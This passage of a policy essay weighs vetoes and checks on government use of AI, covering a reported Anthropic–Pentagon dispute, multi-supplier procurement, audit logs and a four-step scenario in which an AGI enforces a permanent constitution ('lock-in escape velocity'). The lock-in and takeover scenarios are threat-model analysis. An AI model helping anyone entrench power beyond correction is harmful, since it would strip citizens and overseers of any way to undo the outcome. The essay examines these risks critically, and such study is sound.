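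A leader may be able to remove the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not every specialised one, and a government with enough power over a developer could demand a version that never refuses. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some safeguards, such as limits engineers build into a system, are hard for one person to remove, and that leaders might never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arose.

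### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also set limits in its contract with a government. Forethought doubts that companies can police governments in this way. Contracts often forbid a developer from keeping any data about how officials use its models, and much military and intelligence work is secret. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also raised the question of whether a company *should* have this power.

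American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked it to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and Anthropic received the formal label in early March.

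The government argues its case partly on democratic grounds. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". If a president misuses surveillance, Americans can vote out the president's party, a power they don't have over the head of Anthropic.

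The government also argues that an army can't rely on a tool that may refuse to work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing that the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

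Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. If so, a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seems to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

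Two laws let the department exclude a risky supplier, so Anthropic brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mainly for the company in August. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what officials asked it to do. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a new contract.

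In April, a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a war. That comparison did not include the interests of people whom the government might watch.

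The court then upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what officials asked. The majority held that the department had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions about AI regulation. It also held that balancing such risks is the job of the president and the secretary.

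Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

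### Refusing to sell and having a veto

Hegseth's word "veto" is only loosely accurate, because a supplier that declines to sell stops nothing if another company will sell instead. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that OpenAI extended its contract with the Pentagon, although it quickly had to retreat from wording that would have allowed the uses Anthropic feared. Anthropic was in much the same position as an officer who refuses an order and is then replaced.

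If only one company could supply the technology, its refusal would be a real veto, and Hegseth's objection would be much stronger. The company might refuse in order to raise its price or to help a political party, and voters couldn't remove anyone responsible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic but doesn't want companies to set the limits either. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, republished by Homeland Security News Wire, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia complains that Congress has failed to protect people's privacy by law and has left them dependent on "the whims of private companies". A law against mass surveillance would bind the Department of Defense and all its suppliers, and voters could dismiss the legislators who wrote it. Those who want checks to prevent abuse and those who want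 them to produce good government should both prefer such a law to a clause in one company's contract. But passing it would take a majority in Congress and probably the president's signature, while a company can immediately refuse to assist with mass surveillance.

If the department objects to Claude's limits, it has a reason to keep Claude out of military systems, including those that contractors build for it. That objection doesn't justify banning all business between Anthropic and any firm that supplies the military, as Hegseth first announced. The informal veto depends on many people being able to refuse without facing a penalty they can't bear. Someone who sees checks as a way to prevent abuse should therefore worry more about the size of the penalty than about which company wins the contract.

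### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, mainly to protect against secret loyalties. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of delivering compromised systems, a government with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance that all its systems are compromised. With three independent suppliers, this chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 14 per cent. Buying from three suppliers is therefore safer only if the sound systems could stop the compromised ones. For this reason, it matters that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, which Forethought also recommends.

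A supplier's refusal is less useful when the government has other suppliers. If each of three companies would independently refuse an unlawful use four times out of five, all three would refuse only 51 per cent of the time. The government needs just one to agree, which makes the suppliers a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. Having several suppliers protects a country against a disloyal company, but not against a government that goes to another supplier when one refuses, or against a head of state who can make every supplier deliver systems loyal to him.

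Some of soldiers' power to check a government by refusing orders may be passing to engineers. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's Pentagon contract, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could organise around shared limits and pledge individually to boycott certain uses. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. The Federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. AI researchers have bargaining power because their employers pay so much to keep them, but if AI learns to do AI research, as Forethought expects, they will lose that power too.

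### Records, audits and legislators

Legislators can only check uses of AI that they know about, so Forethought wants the US government to log its uses of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Automated systems would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court, and whistleblowers in national security agencies would be free to talk to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on behalf of Congress, would need more capacity to examine secret programmes. Legislators and judges would also have to learn to use AI themselves.

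According to the same article, Congress should make rules that the executive can't change alone. For example, only an internal Department of Defense directive now governs American autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Congress passes few laws, but it could add new rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year.

An AI system's logs help only if somebody wants to read them, and a committee that the president's party controls may not want to. The officials who control the system may also be able to edit its logs, so an outside auditor or court should receive a copy of each log entry as soon as the system creates it.

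Forethought's ideas about weapons come closer to a veto. They include limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. These rules would deliberately disperse power, as an army of human soldiers does without anyone planning it. But getting several approvals takes longer, and the delay could be fatal if missiles are incoming. The requirement is much easier to justify for force that a government uses at home.

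### Who checks the regulator?

All these arrangements give somebody a new power over AI that they may misuse. Congress wrote the supply chain laws to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems, yet Judge Lin found that officials had used one of them against a critic. Even if higher courts decide she was wrong, developers now know how much harm an official can do by labelling them a danger.

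Safety testing carries a similar risk. Forethought reports that a recent executive order will give parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Officials could use that time to find dangers and repair vulnerable systems, but they could also have capabilities that their domestic opponents lack. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

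If a second regulator oversaw the first, it would need a third to watch it. Constitutions avoid this endless series by having institutions check each other in a circle. An agency can test models while courts review its orders, legislators audit its work and voters dismiss the legislators. These checks fail when one party controls most of the institutions, as Levinson and Pildes warned about the branches of American government.

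Separating the agency's jobs would also help. If the officials who judge whether a model is safe are also trying to buy it for the army, a developer that refuses the contract may fear that they will withhold safety approval. Assigning the two jobs to different officials, who answer to different ministers, would make that threat less credible, though a determined president could still pressure both.

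### What a capable state needs

Promotional thinkers can object that these precautions leave out what governments are for. During an epidemic, a health ministry with good AI might find an outbreak days earlier and send nurses where they will save the most lives. Governments also need AI to defend hospitals and power stations against criminals who use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a project to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access to the model, even while the company was suing the government. Regulators need capable systems, at least so that they don't have to rely on developers' own tests.

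Forethought counts the friction of a large bureaucracy among the things that have limited rulers' power. The same friction keeps a sick person waiting months for a disability payment, so someone who values good government will want to remove as much of it as possible. They shouldn't have to accept delayed payments in order to keep repression slow. Legislators could let AI process benefit claims quickly while requiring several human approvals before police can use it to track a protester.

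Forethought accepts that its rules could slow AI adoption and calls this a real disadvantage, because "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". It therefore prefers safeguards that don't greatly reduce what a state can do.

### Rivals with fewer checks

The rivalry objection is that a government without independent courts, competitive elections or reluctant suppliers can adopt military AI faster, so every veto in a democracy helps its rivals, and a democracy that loses a war also loses its vetoes. The objection is strongest if AI progress accelerates, because, as Forethought points out, a delay of a few months could then leave an enormous gap in capabilities.

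Poland's liberum veto supports the objection, because it helped neighbouring monarchies keep the country weak. Democracies in general have a better record. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that since 1816 democracies had won 93 per cent of the wars they started, compared with about 60 per cent for dictatorships. They suggested that leaders who fear voters choose their wars more carefully. Alexander Downes (2009) counted draws, reclassified countries that joined wars late, and found no reliable advantage for democracies. Neither result suggests that elections make countries lose wars, but both are weak evidence about wars in which a few minutes' delay could be decisive.

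The usual reply is that a democracy which centralises control of AI to compete will copy its rival's main weakness. A ruler's mistakes go uncorrected when nobody can contradict him, as China's famine showed. Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders matter more in autocracies supports this reply, although it also means that a rival may get a gifted leader.

Centralisation also makes betrayal more damaging. If a spy or disloyal executive compromises one of five projects, the other four can still detect or resist the betrayal, but compromising a single national project might be enough to control everything. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. Beating a foreign rival would do little for citizens whose own country had been taken over, and Forethought adds that people who seized power in the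 leading country might then be able to dominate the rest of the world.

The reply is convincing about centralisation but doesn't show that a state can safely accept every veto. The risk depends on what the veto covers. A ban on mass surveillance of a country's own citizens gives little help to a foreign army, while a ban on autonomous weapons might give a lot. Anthropic's two restrictions should therefore be considered separately, although the company and the department negotiated over them together. A legislature could keep strict vetoes over the use of AI at home and rely on audits and removal for most military uses, but it would still have to make a difficult choice about weapons that work faster than people can supervise them.

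Rivals could also agree to some of the same limits, so that neither gains by abandoning them. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China about very advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported. The channel could prevent a war if it lets one government explain that an attack by its AI systems was an accident. But neither arrangement lets one country stop the other from training a more dangerous model, putting it in charge of weapons or using it against its own people. The arrangements also aren't enough to show whether either side is keeping its promises. For that, each government would have to let the other inspect some of its data centres, or find a way to monitor the other's from outside.

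## When a mistake cannot be undone

Voters who choose a bad government can usually choose another a few years later, but not if a government or a company has used AI to make itself impossible to remove. A decision is *irreversible* if the people who come to regret it have no realistic way to undo it. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A town can reopen a hospital it should not have closed, but it can't bring back the patients who died in the meantime. A regime that falls after three hundred years was still permanent for nearly everyone who lived under it.

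Irreversible mistakes matter to both conceptions of democracy. Popper's criterion, that people can remove a government without bloodshed, protects nobody if there is no next election. But a lasting veto can also make a mediocre arrangement as hard to undo as a tyranny. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, and Wyoming can veto any change to its equal vote.

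### How rule could become permanent

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future, if humanity survives, deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring humanity's survival. This would make little sense if the effects of today's decisions soon faded. Until now such effects mostly have faded, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and wars and inventions disrupt people's plans.

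Another essay in the series, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), explains how *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could change this. A government that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce it, for example through AI police and soldiers that obey the constitution.
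3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

If the American founders had had such a system, it might still be enforcing the clause that made free states return people who had escaped from slavery. The slave states had enough votes to block an amendment until they lost a civil war.

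A ruler wouldn't need to secure permanent power all at once. Leaders who are safe for ten years could use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, and then for another forty. Forethought calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose a ruler has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. His chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and sooner or later he will almost certainly fall. But if he uses each period to cut the danger to a tenth of what it was, his chance of surviving forever is

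0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … ≈ 89 per cent

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. When he wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 per cent, on one definition of the term. But the ruler's AI systems would also have to stay obedient for centuries, and no rival could be strong enough to overthrow him. Preventive thinkers can take the danger seriously without settling these questions, because even a regime that lasted only a few generations would be a disaster.

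### What permanent tyranny would cost

The preventive argument from permanent loss applies Przeworski's point about precaution to the most extreme case, a permanent tyranny whose mistakes people could never correct. Someone who accepts the argument may reject a large improvement in government to avoid a small rise in the risk of tyranny.

Michael Dickens argues in *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* that *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than any person, would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Today the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, but superintelligence could create one. People would then keep their civil liberties only because the controllers let them. Their position would resemble that of Pettit's slave with a kind master. Dickens writes about civil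 liberties rather than democracy because a majority that controlled a single superintelligence could make everyone else live as it wished.

Some people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) thought that a permanent ruler might be a good one, since a global dictator could well work out what makes the future valuable and then pursue it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) answers that he might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it so that his wishes wouldn't change. The people most likely to win a struggle for such power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, as Forethought points out, and nobody could make them justify their views.

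### What avoiding tyranny would leave out

Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", one that avoids an *existential catastrophe*. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, including a stable global tyranny. Maxipok is close to the preventive conception applied to the whole future.

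*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a counterexample. Small groups of terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 100, the choice is between

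- no world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- a world government: 1 × 95 = 95

Maxipok favours the world government although it is worse on average. The government would be better on average if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse. A comment on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, points out that Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, so one counterexample can't prove it false. The example also doesn't clearly distinguish the two conceptions, because someone who thinks checks should prevent abuse could reject the world government for being authoritarian.

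The promotional argument requires that a future can be free of tyranny and still be far worse than it could have been. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes such a future, a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, happy and at peace, and nature flourishes. Yet this world could have a moral flaw that its people don't notice, as many past societies failed to see what was wrong with slavery. For example, they might own conscious digital beings as property and treat them much worse than they should.

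Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may depend on many factors multiplied together, so one serious flaw can remove most of that value. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth reaches only 10 per cent of its best level, the future is worth 10 per cent of what it could be. If all ten factors reach 80 per cent, it is worth about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰).

This model's score depends on how we group the factors. If we grouped the ten factors into two and rated each at 80 per cent, the same world would score 64 per cent. The score is also a product of positive numbers, so it can't fall below zero, though a future full of torture could be worse than nothing. And some of the argument depends on moral views that many people reject, such as the view that a galaxy full of happy people would be billions of times better than one happy solar system.

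*Convergence and Compromise* reports MacAskill's guess that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. Nobody can measure this, but if the guess is even roughly right, a country that avoids tyranny and does nothing else may secure only a small part of what it could have had.

### A choice between two risks

Suppose a country must choose between two ways of governing advanced AI. Option P subjects every use of the technology to vetoes. Option Q gives an elected government much more freedom to act, which could produce a far better future but also makes it easier for someone to seize power.

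| Outcome | Score | Chance under P | Chance under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny | *T* | 1% | 5% |
| An ordinary free future | 10 | 99% | 85% |
| A much better future | 100 | 0% | 10% |

All the numbers are invented. The average scores are

P = 0.01*T* + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 + 0.01*T*

Q = 0.05*T* + 0.85 × 10 + 0.10 × 100 = 18.5 + 0.05*T*

If permanent tyranny is assigned a value *T* of 0, Q scores higher than P, 18.5 to 9.9. If *T* is −1,000, P scores higher, −0.1 to −31.5. The two options are equal when *T* is −215, so P is better if permanent tyranny is more than 21.5 times as bad as an ordinary free future is good.

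A score of 0 means a future is worth no more than one with no people or other beings in it. Someone who thinks most people under a permanent tyranny would still have lives worth living might score it above 0. Someone who expects the ruler to torture his enemies for as long as he can keep them alive might score it far below −215. Two people can therefore agree about every probability in the table and still choose differently.

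They might also disagree about the probabilities. If the chance of tyranny under Q were 2 per cent instead of 5, and an ordinary future correspondingly more likely, tyranny would have to score below −890 for P to be better. There have been no permanent tyrannies to study, so nobody can tell from past cases whether the risk is 2 per cent or 5 per cent. A designer who weighs all the risks, as Vermeule recommends, would have to rely on judgment to estimate this one.

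The result also depends on whether people can remove a ruler. Suppose permanent tyranny scores −1,000, but people sometimes overthrow the tyrant quickly and return to an ordinary future worth 10. Q becomes the better option if they succeed at least 78 per cent of the time. Institutions that make tyranny easier to escape can therefore justify taking more risks for better government.

### Giving everyone a share

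In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John looks for an arrangement that would satisfy both sides. He proposes building AGI to follow a process he calls *deep democracy*, which responds to everything that every person values and how strongly they value it. This would prevent a dictator from imposing his values and 51 per cent of the people from ignoring the other 49. Everyone's values, however unusual, would have some place in the future.

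John compares his ideal to the aim of bargaining theory. One method, devised by the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply the groups' gains over what each would get without an agreement and choose the plan with the highest product. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a majority and 2 to a minority, while plan B is worth 7 and 6. A majority vote would choose A. If both groups get nothing without an agreement, Nash's method chooses B, because 7 × 6 = 42 is more than 10 × 2 = 20.

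But if the majority already has 6 without an agreement, its gains fall to 4 under plan A and 1 under plan B. The products are then 8 and 6, so the method selects A. People who are content with the status quo have an advantage in this kind of bargaining, just as they do when everyone has a veto.

John also has a promotional argument. If a few uses of resources are vastly better than all others, a future that gives every view a share will include at least some of them. This is true, but it doesn't show that sharing is better on average. Suppose that people hold 100 different moral views, that the right one would make the future worth 1,000, and that each of the others would make it worth 1. A dictator with a randomly chosen view gives an average of

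0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99

If each view instead controls a hundredth of the resources, and value rises in proportion to resources, the total is also 10.99, but it is certain.

Trade could make it higher. A group that wants only to live well on Earth could let another group use distant galaxies, and each might get nearly everything it wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively suggests that spreading power also makes it easier for people to pay together for things that many of them value. Suppose ten people each have £100, and each values a pound spent on ending factory farming at 30 pence, whoever spends it. Alone, each would rather buy luxuries. If all ten agree to give their money, each gives up £100 of luxuries for something they value at £300. A dictator with the same values and the whole £1,000 would still buy luxuries, because he would otherwise give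 up £1,000 of them for something he values at £300.

One danger of bargaining is that a group could threaten to torture animals unless another group that cares about animals gives up some of its resources. Forethought warns that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the value of the future.

Who is included also matters. Dickens points out that liberalism has done little for farmed animals, and that nobody will give each of them a superintelligent assistant. Deep democracy could help animals if enough people cared about them, but the animals would have no say of their own. People born later might also have no say if engineers built the process around the values of everyone alive at the time and left no way to revise it.

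### Expiry dates and staged decisions

One way to keep such a system open to revision is to make it temporary. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within that period, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. Madison replied that a government might lapse before people agreed on a new one, and that they would fight over property whenever the laws protecting it were about to expire.

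Madison's objection is strongest against letting every law expire together. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes more narrowly that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set time, perhaps twenty years, unless renewed. This would suit subjects on which nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space. The time limit could also depend on how much computing has taken place, since AI might bring a century of change within a few years.

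The international satellite organisation Intelsat began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat's members could still bargain after five years. A government that had reached lock-in escape velocity could ignore an expiry date, so a time limit works only if people outside the government can still enforce it.

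A temporary veto is another possibility. For example, two fifths of a legislature might be able to postpone an irreversible decision, such as putting AI in command of the police, for a year. Opponents would have time to find mistakes and persuade the public, but they could not block the decision forever.

Dickens sketches a staged plan for superintelligence itself:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
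2. Build a slightly better model, but not one that could defeat all the existing assistants combined.
3. Give everyone the new model, and repeat.

A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict it couldn't win. Dickens gives the plan a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. It fails if attack is much easier than defence, because one person with a bad motive could then do enormous damage. It also needs an international agreement to keep progress slow, with monitoring and a way to shut down anyone who cheats. He would rather use that kind of agreement to pause the development of dangerous AI.

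### When waiting is irreversible too

Staged decisions look attractive in the choice between P and Q. Suppose the country adopts P for twenty years, learns how to govern AI safely, and then gets the same 10 per cent chance of a much better future with no added risk of tyranny. This plan's average score is 18.9 if tyranny counts as 0 and 8.9 if it counts as −1,000, higher than both P and Q in either case.

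This assumes that the opportunity will still be there after twenty years. If tyranny counts as 0, waiting is better than Q only if the opportunity is at least 96 per cent likely to survive the delay, but if tyranny counts as −1,000, waiting is better even if the opportunity disappears. However, rivals might use the time to build dangerous systems of their own. If that raised the risk of tyranny to 5 per cent, waiting twenty years would leave the country with the same odds that Q offered at the start.

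Forethought sees this problem in proposals to slow AI down. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other might race ahead, and governments would struggle to enforce limits on software improvements. But the leaders of both countries have reason to fear an upheaval that might remove them from power, and each would probably discover if the other started racing. They could then respond, so breaking a promise would bring only a short advantage. Cooperation therefore has a better chance than if each country had to choose once and in secret, although a short advantage might be enough if AI were improving very quickly.

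People can also die while a legislature waits. By the earlier calculation for committees, members of a large assembly who think a wrongful action is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal should require 80 per cent of the votes to act. That threshold may suit an irreversible decision they can safely postpone. But if wrongly refusing would also cause a permanent loss of the same size, the two mistakes are equally bad, and a simple majority is enough.

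Pausing AI development can even create the power it was meant to prevent. Someone has to inspect data centres, punish developers who break the rules and decide when the pause should end. A single international project with these powers might control the only superintelligence when work resumed. An expiry date would help, if the people enforcing the pause couldn't extend it themselves.
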